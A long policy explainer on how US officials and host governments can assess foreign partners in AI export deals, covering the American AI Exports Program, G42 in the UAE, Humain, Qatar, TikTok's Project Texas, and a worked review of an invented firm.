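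If the deal includes advanced chips that need an export licence, BIS can examine the local partner later. Approval under the American AI Exports Program doesn't guarantee a licence, but Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists faster licence processing among its benefits. A package of cloud software may need no hardware licence, in which case possibly no US official would ever examine the local firm. The program's website describes its packages as "vetted", but a foreign ministry shouldn't assume that this includes the company that will install the software.

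Commerce could close much of this gap by making approval provisional. Once the consortium had a buyer, it would name each partner with access to servers, weights or customer data. Federal support would begin only after Commerce had checked those partners' owners.

#### The exception for national champions

A National Champion Enterprise can have its leading role only in its home country. If G42 had this status for a package in the United Arab Emirates, for example, it could not also hold the status for a package in Saudi Arabia.

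Allowing a foreign company to lead only in its home country makes more sense politically than as a security measure. A host government may refuse a package unless its own company has a leading role, and the United States has little reason to promote a foreign competitor in third countries. But a partner has the same access to chips and weights at home as it would abroad, and its government can put more pressure on it at home. The restriction mainly limits how many sites one foreign firm can lead.

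### The first 33 packages

Commerce received 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It named the first 33 successful consortia, representing 42 percent of the applications, on 16 November and may still approve others. It had intended to decide on each application within 60 days of finding it complete, which would have meant decisions by about the end of September even for applications that arrived on the last day.

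Salesforce, a US business-software company, leads one of the 33 groups. Its package runs on its own cloud and lets customers use AI agents based on models from Salesforce or other developers (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*). The partner risk with such a package is mostly about customers' data and who administers the software, since there may be no local chips to divert.

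No foreign company can formally lead any of the 33 consortia, because the rules require the "anchor member" that submits the proposal to be American and have no foreign parent. A foreign firm could still lead the hardware or model layer as a National Champion Enterprise. Stan mentions no such firm in the first group, although there may be one. She mentions reports that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will be named "AI national champions", but these companies are American and that label is different.

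Applications for single deals opened on 30 November. These consortia form around a specific opportunity, so they will probably know the buyer, and often the local partner, when they apply. Commerce could therefore require those names in the application.

### The case for exclusion

The programme's ban reflects a wider argument that some firms are unacceptable whatever they promise. It can be set out in five steps:

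1. A hostile state can compel the firm to help it.
2. The firm's job gives it access that the state could misuse.
3. The exporter or host probably wouldn't detect the misuse in time.
4. Some of the damage would be irreversible.
5. No condition would reduce the risk enough while the firm kept its access.

If all five are true, the firm should not have the job, even if it is honest today. The risk accumulates over time, and a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that a state will use its power over the firm, the chance that it does so at least once in ten years is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98^10).

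Treating every company that a foreign state can compel as an unacceptable risk could exclude too many partners. American courts and agencies can compel Microsoft and AWS, so a host that followed the argument strictly would exclude them as well. The usual answer is that the United States is not hostile and has judges who can refuse such demands. That is reasonable for Qatar now, but it makes the argument depend on a state's intentions, which can change within the life of a data centre. The argument also needs a limit on what counts as compulsion, because nearly every large technology company has staff, suppliers or customers in China, and excluding all of them would leave almost no partners.

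The access a foreign state can gain through a company depends on the company's role in the project. A state that controls a data-centre operator may be able to reach everything on the servers, while a state that controls the maker of the perimeter fence gains very little. This is a reason to exclude a company from particular roles rather than from the whole project. Britain did this in January 2020, when it kept Huawei out of the most sensitive functions and capped its share elsewhere.

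Some kinds of misuse are also harder to detect than others. An inspector can find that a rack is missing, and a meter can show that a small customer is using a megawatt, but a copy of the weights or a carefully made backdoor may leave no trace. Supporters of exclusion have a better case when they rely on the firm's access and legal exposure, which a reviewer can establish. They sometimes treat the lack of evidence of an attack as a reason for more suspicion, but by that reasoning nothing could ever clear the firm.

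Some damage can be undone. If a partner shuts down the servers, a host with backups and another site can recover. But nobody can recall leaked medical records or stolen model weights. If a customer barred from using the chips rents them anyway, the operator can close its account, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained. A site that runs only an open-weight model on public data has little secret material to lose, though the partner could still tamper with the model's answers.

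Conditions help only to the extent that someone can enforce them against the firm and its government. Kaspersky's offer of outside inspection failed on this point because an inspector who approves the current software can't vouch for later updates.

The argument therefore holds for a firm that a hostile state can compel and that would operate servers holding a closed-weight model or a government's confidential data. It is much weaker for a supplier that delivers a simple part and never connects to it again. The programme's majority-ownership test doesn't follow this distinction, because it bars a Chinese-owned firm from even minor local support work but allows a firm with a 49 percent Chinese shareholder to run the whole site.

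### The case that refusal helps a rival

The opposing argument compares approval with what would happen otherwise:

1. The host country will build an AI system whether or not the United States approves the partner.
2. A rival supplier, usually a Chinese one, can provide an adequate system.
3. The host will turn to that rival if the United States refuses.
4. A Chinese system would be worse for the United States than an American one with a doubtful partner.

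The United States should therefore approve the partner. This reasoning is part of the programme's own test. According to the call for proposals, the national-interest case is generally stronger in markets where US support could decide whether a buyer chooses American technology or that of a country of concern. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt argues that continued American leadership depends on exporting AI to allies.

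The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, accepts much of this argument in its advice to the Commerce Department on the programme. It sees a temporary opportunity to persuade undecided countries, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, to adopt American AI before they adopt China's. But its evidence reveals weaknesses in the argument.

Refusing a partner gives nothing to a rival if the project has no customers, and some hosts may not build at all. IFP notes that many governments have large ambitions for AI but little idea of what they need it for. Its example is a 1-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled.

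China's ability to replace an American supplier depends on the size of the project. According to IFP, China is far behind the United States in deploying chips at scale but may be able to compete for smaller projects by combining a modest number of chips with other equipment. A threat to buy from China is therefore more believable from a country that wants a few hundred chips for its ministries than from one with a project like Qatar's, for which the U.S. Department of Commerce expects to allow exports worth tens of billions of dollars. However, the largest buyers have the most money and diplomatic attention to press their case.

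Refusing one partner also doesn't mean refusing the country, because the host could choose another local firm, give the distrusted one a smaller role, or let an American company run the site. The argument holds only if the host insists on that partner in that role.

Losing a sale to a Chinese supplier may do the United States less harm than supplying an unreliable partner. If Huawei builds the data centre, the United States loses the contract and probably some influence, but no American chips or model weights are at risk there. If an unreliable partner gets American chips and rents them to Chinese developers, China gains the computing power that the export controls were meant to deny it.

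To compare refusal with approval, the reviewer has to estimate how likely each outcome of refusal is and how much harm it would cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that approving the partner would cause an expected harm of 10 and a Chinese system would cause 15. If the host would respond to a refusal by either buying the Chinese system or building nothing, which causes no harm, refusal is worse than approval only if the chance of a Chinese sale is above two thirds (10 ÷ 15). If the host is instead equally likely to buy the Chinese system or accept an American operator, with an expected harm of 3, the expected harm from refusal is 9 (half of 15 plus half of 3), slightly less than from approval. An official who relies on the rival-supplier argument should be able to replace these numbers with real estimates.

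Exporters and hosts both gain if the reviewer overestimates the chance of a Chinese sale. A company can warn of a Chinese sale to any customer, and a host that knows the warning works can invite a Chinese bid just to get better terms. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence such as a written offer, available Chinese chips and a delivery date. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) calls on the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Government support for such deals wins no market from China.

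The two arguments conflict most directly in Brazil and Indonesia. IFP recommends giving these countries priority because American and Chinese firms are competing there. In its November rule on remote access, BIS named both among five countries with a high risk of diversion.

### Data centres abroad run by American companies

For countries that are not close US allies, IFP prefers that American companies run the cloud services themselves, inside the host country or elsewhere. A cloud operator can identify its customers, keep records of how they use the chips, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. A company that sells the chips outright loses most of that control. Cloud services can also start sooner if the company already has a data centre with spare capacity.

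The model is already common. According to IFP, as of 2025 American companies accounted for more than half of investment in AI data centres outside the United States and directly operated more than a quarter of the sites. Two thirds of the chips in the Qatar deal are for sites that US companies will run. The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempts such companies from the special licence requirement in the five high-risk countries if they file reports.

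This arrangement weakens both opposing arguments. It removes the local firm from the job where compulsion would be most dangerous, and the host still gets its AI system. Because the American company supplies the software as well as the chips, a Chinese competitor has less chance to sell its own platform on American hardware.

Host governments have good reason to hesitate, however. IFP lists "stickiness" among the advantages of cloud services, because recurring payments tie commercial success to long-term dependence on American infrastructure. A host government could refuse for the same reason. IFP acknowledges that most countries want American technology without American dependency, and suggests offering data centres inside the country, confidential computing, and tools that let the host test the models itself. These measures give the host more privacy and more knowledge of what it is buying,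 but they don't stop the operator from obeying a US government order to end the service.

An American operator isn't automatically secure either. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain Pentagon systems for years, and a front customer can deceive a US company as easily as a Malaysian one. An American operator also has to hire local technicians and obey local courts, and it can't protect the building from a missile. A reviewer who prefers an American operator should ask it the same questions about staff, customers and maintenance as a local partner.

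## Conditions that reduce the risk, and whether they can be trusted

Putting an American company in charge of the servers is one of many **conditions** that a reviewer can attach to an approval. Conditions, also called mitigation, are duties that a partner accepts as the price of taking part. The risk that remains once they are in force is the **residual risk**. There are four kinds of condition, depending on what they change:

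- **Ownership conditions** change who can give the partner orders. A foreign owner may have to sell its stake (divestment) or let approved citizens vote its shares (a proxy board). Under a security agreement, it keeps its shares and some board seats, but government-approved directors control access to sensitive material.
- **Access conditions** limit who can reach the chips, weights and data. Examples are staff screening, separated networks and a trusted operator.
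- **Visibility conditions** let someone outside the company see what it does, through audits, inspections or telemetry (automatic reports from the machines).
- **Penalty conditions** make a breach expensive. The partner may lose its licences or pay a fine, or its government may have promised to answer for it.

Visibility and penalties deter cheating only in combination. A partner that cares only about money will obey a rule if p × L > G, where p is the chance that someone detects a breach, L is what the partner would then lose, and G is what it would gain by cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that renting chips to a barred customer would earn $50 million and that losing all future chip deliveries would cost $1 billion. Any chance of detection above 5 percent would then deter the partner. If most of the chips have already arrived and the remaining loss is only $60 million, the chance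 must exceed about 83 percent.

The formula fails if the partner's government wants a model's weights badly enough to accept any penalty. Ownership and access conditions can still help, because they take away the means of getting the weights.

### G42's break with China

G42, the Abu Dhabi company behind the UAE's AI campus, has accepted conditions of all four kinds. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

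Huawei once provided G42's technology infrastructure, according to Fortune (2023). The Middle East Institute lists a partnership with the Chinese genetics company BGI, an investment in TikTok's owner ByteDance, and a $10 billion fund with an office in Shanghai. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US officials had pressed G42 to cut such ties. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, replied that he had not read the article but "got the gist", and that the company had ways to protect data, which he did not describe (*The Circuit*, "G42 CEO hits back at allegations").

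About a week later G42 announced that it would replace its Chinese hardware with American equipment. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times, as Fortune (2023) reported.

G42 also gave up its Chinese investments, but Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, had taken over its China fund. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority, presents this as a possible attempt to hide the connection, though the transfer alone doesn't prove that. To judge whether the divestment was real, a reviewer would need to know who controls Lunate and whether G42 kept any right to the profits or to buy the fund back.

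### Microsoft's investment in 2024

In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it is a contract between the companies, which they negotiated with input from both governments, as Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, explains. Its text is still secret, but Chavez collected the terms that have become public:

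- G42 must comply with US export law, raise its security standards and identify its customers in order to exclude Chinese ones.
- A joint committee of the two companies is meant to meet every quarter to review compliance.
- If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts.

Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault", a locked area inside the data centre for advanced chips and model weights.

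The agreement makes Microsoft the main enforcer, although Microsoft owns part of G42 and profits from G42's use of its cloud. Microsoft has a strong reason to prevent a scandal, but less reason to publicise a small breach. A government that signed the agreement would not have this commercial conflict of interest, though it might have diplomatic ones.

Fortune (2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the investment a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei. However, Chavez describes the removal of Huawei's equipment as G42's own decision, not a requirement of the agreement. If so, G42 could buy from Huawei again without breaking its contract with Microsoft, although it would risk its supply of American chips.

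In September 2024 the US government approved advanced chips for a site inside a G42 data centre. G42 owns the building, but Microsoft operates the site and runs its cloud and AI software. This is a stronger safeguard than a promise from G42 to screen its customers, because Microsoft's staff control the accounts. But it seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates, which leaves out many of G42's other projects.

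### The campus and the first chips

The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is part of a framework that the US and UAE governments announced in May 2025. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt group of data centres that G42 is building and paying for. Chavez expected American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, to run the main AI systems there. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies would get the rest.

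The announcements gave few details about who could use the chips, as Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* pointed out at the time. By October 2025, Stargate UAE still had no public equivalent of the Microsoft agreement. The US government approved the first exports that month, but only for American companies in the UAE.

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about them. The government had therefore announced its decision while it was still discussing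 the conditions, which could have weakened its bargaining position.

Deliveries were slow. The UAE's ambassador did not confirm until May 2026 that a first batch had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

### What G42 does at its sites

When Washington left G42 out of the first approvals, the company defended its security in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Semafor reports that G42 uses only Western-made hardware in its data centres and keeps the AI servers physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems. The company screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work in the data centres. Telemetry alerts G42 to unusual computing activity, which might mean a customer is training a very large model.

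Separating the servers from the cooling controls addresses a real weakness, because an intruder could otherwise use one to reach the other. The ban on Chinese staff can be checked fairly easily, but it isn't a complete safeguard, because an intelligence service can recruit people of any nationality. G42 also uses encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a general US government standard for encryption modules, though Semafor calls it "military-level". A newer version has replaced the standard, which doesn't certify the security of a whole data centre.

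These controls mainly let G42 see what its own customers are doing. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" to show American officials that nobody was using its chips improperly. The UAE Embassy describes it as a pilot that uses cryptography to track every workload and token.

Recording every token could be a large improvement on occasional visits. If the records are complete, American officials could notice a new customer within minutes. But the records show only which account did the work, and a front company can open an account. Someone also has to check that every chip reports to the system and that G42 can't change the records before sending them. Helberg called the framework voluntary, so G42 might be able to withdraw from it without breaking any rule.

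Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 could define the standards by which others will judge it. Having G42 build the system is less of a problem if an independent team controls the signing keys and tests the software. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether one does.

### The UAE's new export status

On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favoured category that includes many close US allies, and removed it from two groups of countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

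The new status does not by itself open the UAE to AI chips. BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted three groups of recipients, which it lists in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

| Recipient | Licence-free chips | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Yes | Does not cover state-owned companies or contractors |
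| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice |
| Eight US companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |

Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense and Energy departments no role, though they take part in ordinary licensing decisions.

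#### Whether the earlier conditions survive

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) objects that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions on its earlier shipments. The government had imposed those conditions through export licences, so they don't automatically apply to chips that need no licence. Just Security also found no new security commitments from the UAE in return. BIS does mention one general commitment, to prevent the diversion and misuse of US technology, but it gives the most detail about a promise to invest in American AI infrastructure.

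Just Security also warned that the change removed the limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in the UAE. BIS has since restored part of that protection. The July rule keeps export controls based on end use and end users, and Morrison Foerster describes the November restriction on remote access as an end-use control. G42 therefore probably needs a licence to buy chips that it plans to rent in large amounts to Chinese customers. Smaller amounts remain below the threshold, and the rule doesn't replace the inspections or reports that a licence might have required.

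#### Becoming a US company

If G42 and Core42 don't "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase. It could refer to where a company is incorporated or headquartered, or to who owns or controls it. Just Security mentions reports of an Emirati promise that American investors would own most of G42.

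If passive American funds bought 51 percent of G42 but its Emirati shareholders kept the right to appoint the chief executive, the same people in Abu Dhabi would still control it. An American parent company would make it easier for US courts to obtain documents and punish executives, but the chips and most of the staff would still be in the UAE.

G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). Another possibility is forming a new company based in the United States. G42 declined to comment, and nobody has announced a decision.

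TNW argues that ownership is attractive to G42 because, unlike its current permission, it wouldn't need renewing. That is only partly true, since BIS could still change its rules. Because the current permission expires, Washington can refuse to renew it after the first chips have arrived. A company planning a data centre for ten years understandably wants more certainty, but a permanent permission would weaken one of the few penalties the US government can impose without going to court.

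### Allegations about transfers and money

The most serious allegation about G42's past is that its technology reached the Chinese military through Huawei. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that US intelligence agencies had learned of this in 2022. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, the technology included software to improve the flight of air-to-air missiles. The newspaper's sources thought it had helped extend the missiles' range.

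The report relied on unnamed sources, and it was unclear whether G42 knew how the Chinese military would use the technology. The transfer may not have broken any law. It happened before G42's break with China, so it isn't evidence that the later conditions failed. But if the account is correct, G42 either missed a military use in its earlier checks on a partner or ignored it. Helberg told Congress in 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, G42 had severed its ties to China.

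A second set of allegations concerns the approvals. Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for about $500 million. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee cite reports that at least $187 million went to Trump family entities. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board. In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Tahnoon also chairs, would use World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

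MGX also appears in the July 2026 rule, in which BIS promised to "favorably review" applications to export chips and servers to the UAE that involve the firm. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

The Senate Democrats suggest a possible "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected that suggestion, saying it wrongly assumed that the UAE had received technology it could not otherwise have had, when the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct.

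The order of events doesn't prove that the investments caused the approvals. The Biden administration had already approved chips for Microsoft's site at G42, and the Trump administration favoured chip exports to the Gulf generally. The financial ties still matter to a reviewer, because a penalty depends on officials being willing to impose it. If those officials' superiors profit from a relationship with the partner's chairman, outsiders have less reason to expect enforcement, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

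### The terms for Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs, belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Its access varies by project. Amazon Web Services (AWS) will run the cloud in an "AI Zone" that the two companies are developing for more than $5 billion. Humain will run the servers itself in a separate group of data centres with Nvidia chips, so a condition that AWS applies in the AI Zone would not cover them. Chavez found no published security agreement for either project in October 2025.

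The Saudi and US governments signed a Strategic AI Partnership in November 2025. Middle East AI News' *US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership signed* reports that it covers chips, infrastructure, skills and investment. The Qatar deal of November 2026 is somewhat more specific about security, though the U.S. Department of Commerce lists only the topics the requirements cover.

| | Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Qatar, November 2026 |
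|---|---|---|
| Chips for the national company | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for Humain | Up to 100,000 "advanced chips" for Qai |
| Chips for US operators | Not part of the Humain approval | Up to 200,000 |
| Period | Not stated | Through 2028 |
| Published security terms | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | Requirements on physical access, remote access and customer checks |
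| Who monitors | BIS | BIS |

The chip totals aren't directly comparable because a GB300 is a particular product, while "advanced chips" could mean models with very different computing power. Qatar's agreement reserves two thirds of the chips for American operators, less than the four fifths in the preliminary UAE plan. Such a split is one of the few access conditions whose basic terms are public.

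The Commerce Department compares Qatar's requirements with those in earlier regional deals, but outsiders can't read either set. The department has not published how often inspectors may visit, whether the host can refuse them, which records the companies must keep, or what happens to installed chips after a breach. Outsiders also can't tell whether Qai's conditions are stricter than those for the American operators.

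Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a site's locks and cameras would help an intruder. How often inspections happen and what the penalties are for refusing an inspection are less sensitive. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls for a clearer plan for AI exports to the Gulf, and its policy ideas include making requirements public.

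#### Pax Silica

Governments have also made joint promises through **Pax Silica**, a US-led initiative to protect the AI supply chain. The UAE signed the initiative's declaration in January 2026. On 15 November, the UAE, Qatar, the United States and seven other countries endorsed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups, including one on technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) does not list Saudi Arabia among the ten countries.

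These declarations make it diplomatically harder for a government to tolerate diversion. They are much weaker than a licence condition because, as Bureaucracy Times points out, the San Francisco text leaves open how the countries will carry out their commitments. A useful government guarantee would name the official who must admit inspectors and state what the country will do if its company breaks the rules.

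### Project Texas

The video app TikTok tested whether strict conditions could make a foreign owner acceptable. Its parent, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, and US officials feared that China could obtain Americans' data or secretly influence what they watched. In response, TikTok developed a plan called Project Texas while negotiating with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The company offered a draft agreement in August 2022 and later said it had spent more than $2 billion on the plan.

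The plan included all four kinds of condition:

1. A separate American subsidiary would handle US users' data, and its directors would need the US government's approval.
2. The American company Oracle would store the data and control access to it.
3. Oracle would examine TikTok's source code and build the app from the code it had checked, while outside auditors and monitors watched for breaches.
4. The government could suspend TikTok in the United States after certain breaches.

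Under the proposed arrangement, ByteDance would have remained TikTok's owner, and its engineers in China would have continued to work on the software. The US government concluded that it could not properly monitor the arrangement or trust ByteDance to comply. ByteDance had weakened its case in December 2022, when it admitted that employees had used TikTok data to try to find journalists' sources.

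The clearest practical problem was the amount of code, which the US government put at 2 billion lines. It said Oracle expected to need three years to review it all, or about 1.8 million lines a day, while ByteDance's engineers kept changing the code. Britain's Huawei inspectors had faced the same problem with far less code. The power to suspend TikTok didn't solve it, since the US government could use it only after noticing a breach.

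TikTok argued that officials had stopped negotiating seriously and had never explained why its safeguards were inadequate. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies.

#### What the courts accepted

A federal appeals court upheld the law in December 2024. It accepted the government's concerns about data and manipulation, and deferred to officials' judgment that Project Texas was insufficient. The government had acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The court didn't require such proof, because the law was meant to prevent future harm.

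The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, but on narrower grounds. It relied on the risk that China would collect data about TikTok's roughly 170 million American users, not on possible manipulation. It also held that the government did not have to choose the least restrictive remedy. Both courts allowed Congress to decide that monitoring would not work well enough for this company and this owner, without finding that monitoring can never work.

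#### What the joint venture changed

In January 2026 TikTok completed the transfer of much of its US business to a joint venture. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and MGX each took 15 percent. Bloomberg's *Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX Weigh 45% TikTok Stake, Board Seats* (2025) had reported that they were discussing stakes of that size. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent at which the law treats a company as under a foreign adversary's control. Americans hold most of the board seats.

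The main change from Project Texas is that ByteDance no longer owns the company that protects the data. A US-majority board can refuse ByteDance's instructions without waiting for a monitor to discover a problem. Oracle still stores the data and checks the software, and the joint venture is responsible for retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. But ByteDance created that algorithm and kept the advertising and online shopping businesses, so it and the joint venture still have to work together.

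The law also forbids an operational relationship between the divested business and ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm. President Trump determined in September 2025 that the planned deal satisfied the law. Critics doubt this, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right without the licensing contract and access to the software.

One of Bloomberg's sources said the administration had encouraged MGX to join the non-Chinese buyers. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon, whose AI company had to prove that it had left China, and MGX holds 15 percent of the company meant to free TikTok from Chinese control. That stake doesn't give MGX control by itself, but it shows that requiring non-Chinese owners is different from requiring American ones.

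A national AI project differs from TikTok in ways that help the reviewer. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can read 2 billion lines of code, and the exporter can stop future shipments. A partner that writes the management software and updates it every day poses a problem more like TikTok's. If the reviewer can't follow those changes, more frequent reports from the partner may not help.

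### What an outsider can verify

Outsiders such as foreign ministries, independent auditors and legislators may want to know whether the conditions work. What they can find out depends on their access to the site and the contracts.

| Condition | What an outsider can check with enough access | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Divestment | Share transfers, voting rights and buy-back agreements | That the buyer has no secret understanding with the seller |
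| Removal of Chinese equipment | The equipment in the racks and the purchase records | That none returns after the visit |
| American operator | Administrator accounts and the contract | The operator's staff and its willingness to report problems |
| Separated networks | Whether a test connection gets through | That the partner keeps the networks separate |
| Staff and customer screening | A sample of the files | That nobody is acting for someone else |
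| Telemetry | The software, signing keys and a comparison with the installed chips | That no machine is missing and the named customers are the real ones |
| Loss of licences | The written rule and its past use | That officials will enforce it against a valued partner |
| Government guarantee | The text of the promise | That the government will carry it out in a crisis |

Access is the main obstacle to verifying these conditions. In 2024 the UAE's ambassador stopped staff of a US congressional committee from meeting G42, according to an unnamed committee spokesperson in WebJosh's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*. A meeting is different from an inspection, but the episode illustrates why a right of entry for inspectors should be agreed in writing before the chips arrive.

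Without such access, the public can't confirm that the Huawei equipment is gone, that the common operating picture covers every chip, or that G42's customer checks work. It can confirm only which companies are approved and when G42's permission expires. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and may know much more, but it hasn't published any results from these sites.

It could publish some without exposing the sites' defences, as Britain's oversight board for the Huawei evaluation centre did in its annual reports. A similar report on G42, Humain and Qai could give the number of inspections, the share of chips inspectors had located, and any breaches the companies had failed to correct.

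## A worked assessment of one partner

The security terms for G42, Humain and Qai are mostly secret, so this example uses an invented firm, Saltmarsh Compute. Every figure about it, including the probabilities, is also invented.

Saltmarsh operates a data centre in its home country with 20,000 accelerators. Each has a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000, the same as Nvidia's B200. The firm also hosts a closed-weight American model for the home country's government. A sovereign wealth fund owns 55 percent of Saltmarsh and public shareholders own 30 percent. The other 15 percent belongs to an investment fund whose ultimate parent is in a country of concern under the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act. One customer, which has a Chinese parent, rents 300 accelerators. The reviewer is an American official, and the home country, like Qatar, needs a US licence for its chips.

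### The order of review

| Step | Evidence the reviewer needs | What to do if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Role and access | Contracts, network plans, a list of everyone with an administrator account or a key to the server rooms | Assume the firm can reach everything its job normally involves |
| 2. Ownership | Share register, articles of association, shareholder agreements and loans, up to each ultimate parent | Assume the unknown holder has the strongest rights that the other documents leave room for |
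| 3. Legal bars | Screening results, chips per customer and site, licences, written answers from regulators | Wait, because no condition can replace a licence |
| 4. Harms | For each harm, the route the firm could use and the record that would reveal it | Assume the route is open and nobody would notice |
| 5. Conditions | The signed text and a successful test at the site | Give the condition no credit |
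| 6. Residual risk | Estimates of the benefit, the loss and the yearly chance of harm, with reasons | Work out how effective the conditions would have to be, and ask whether anyone can defend that figure |
| 7. Decision | Written reasons and the facts they rely on | Delay the approval |
| 8. New review | A list of events and the person who must report each one | Put an early expiry date on the approval |

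The assumptions in the last column are harsh, but Saltmarsh can remove most of them by producing a document.

### Where published questionnaires differ

The closest published model is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*. Data centres answer its questions when they apply to become "validated end-users", which can receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In the June 2026 text, the questions begin with the company's name, addresses and ownership, then cover the goods it wants and their uses. Questions about staff access to the data centre come well into the second part.

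That order suits a form because an agency has to know who is applying. But a reviewer should look at access first because it determines how thoroughly to investigate ownership. A 15 percent shareholder with a questionable parent company matters a great deal if the firm can copy model weights, but hardly at all if the firm only does landscaping.

The questionnaire has also become less demanding in places. The original version, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in October 2024, asked every data centre for a list of current and potential customers, unless the law or other exceptional circumstances prevented it, and for a plan to keep out all equipment of Chinese origin. Amendments in January 2025 limited the customer question to applicants seeking approval for a single country, and the equipment question to specified types. They also added a useful question, asking single-country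 applicants how they would verify that chips had not left the country. The amendments came with the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS rescinded in November 2026, so an applicant should check which wording now applies. The reviewer needs Saltmarsh's full customer list. If local privacy law forbids sending it abroad, an independent auditor could read it in the country.

US telecoms reviews also start with ownership. Mondaq's *Standard Team Telecom Questions Take Effect Completing FCC's Modernization Effort* describes six questionnaires for companies that need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. They cover corporate structure and shareholders, then relationships with foreign entities, then finances. Applicants used to receive security questions only after filing, but the standard questions are now public in advance. Reviewers of AI partners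 should also publish their questions in advance, because it is easier to insist on an answer before ministers have announced the deal. The order used here puts a firm's finances with ownership, because a lender can have as much influence as a shareholder.

The April 2026 call for proposals for the American AI Exports Program lists its requirements in a more commercial order. The International Trade Administration asks for the consortium's members and their ownership, then the package, the target markets, the business model and the federal support applicants want. Disclosures about hardware from countries of concern come seventh and export-control information eighth. Describing the local partners is optional, so Saltmarsh might not appear in the proposal.

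### What Saltmarsh can reach

Saltmarsh operates the data centre, hosts the government's model and sells computing power. Its technicians can open the servers, and its administrators can see which customer uses which chips. Job titles alone are not enough evidence of who has this access, so the reviewer should compare the list of administrator accounts with the staff list and ask about every account that belongs to an outside maintenance company.

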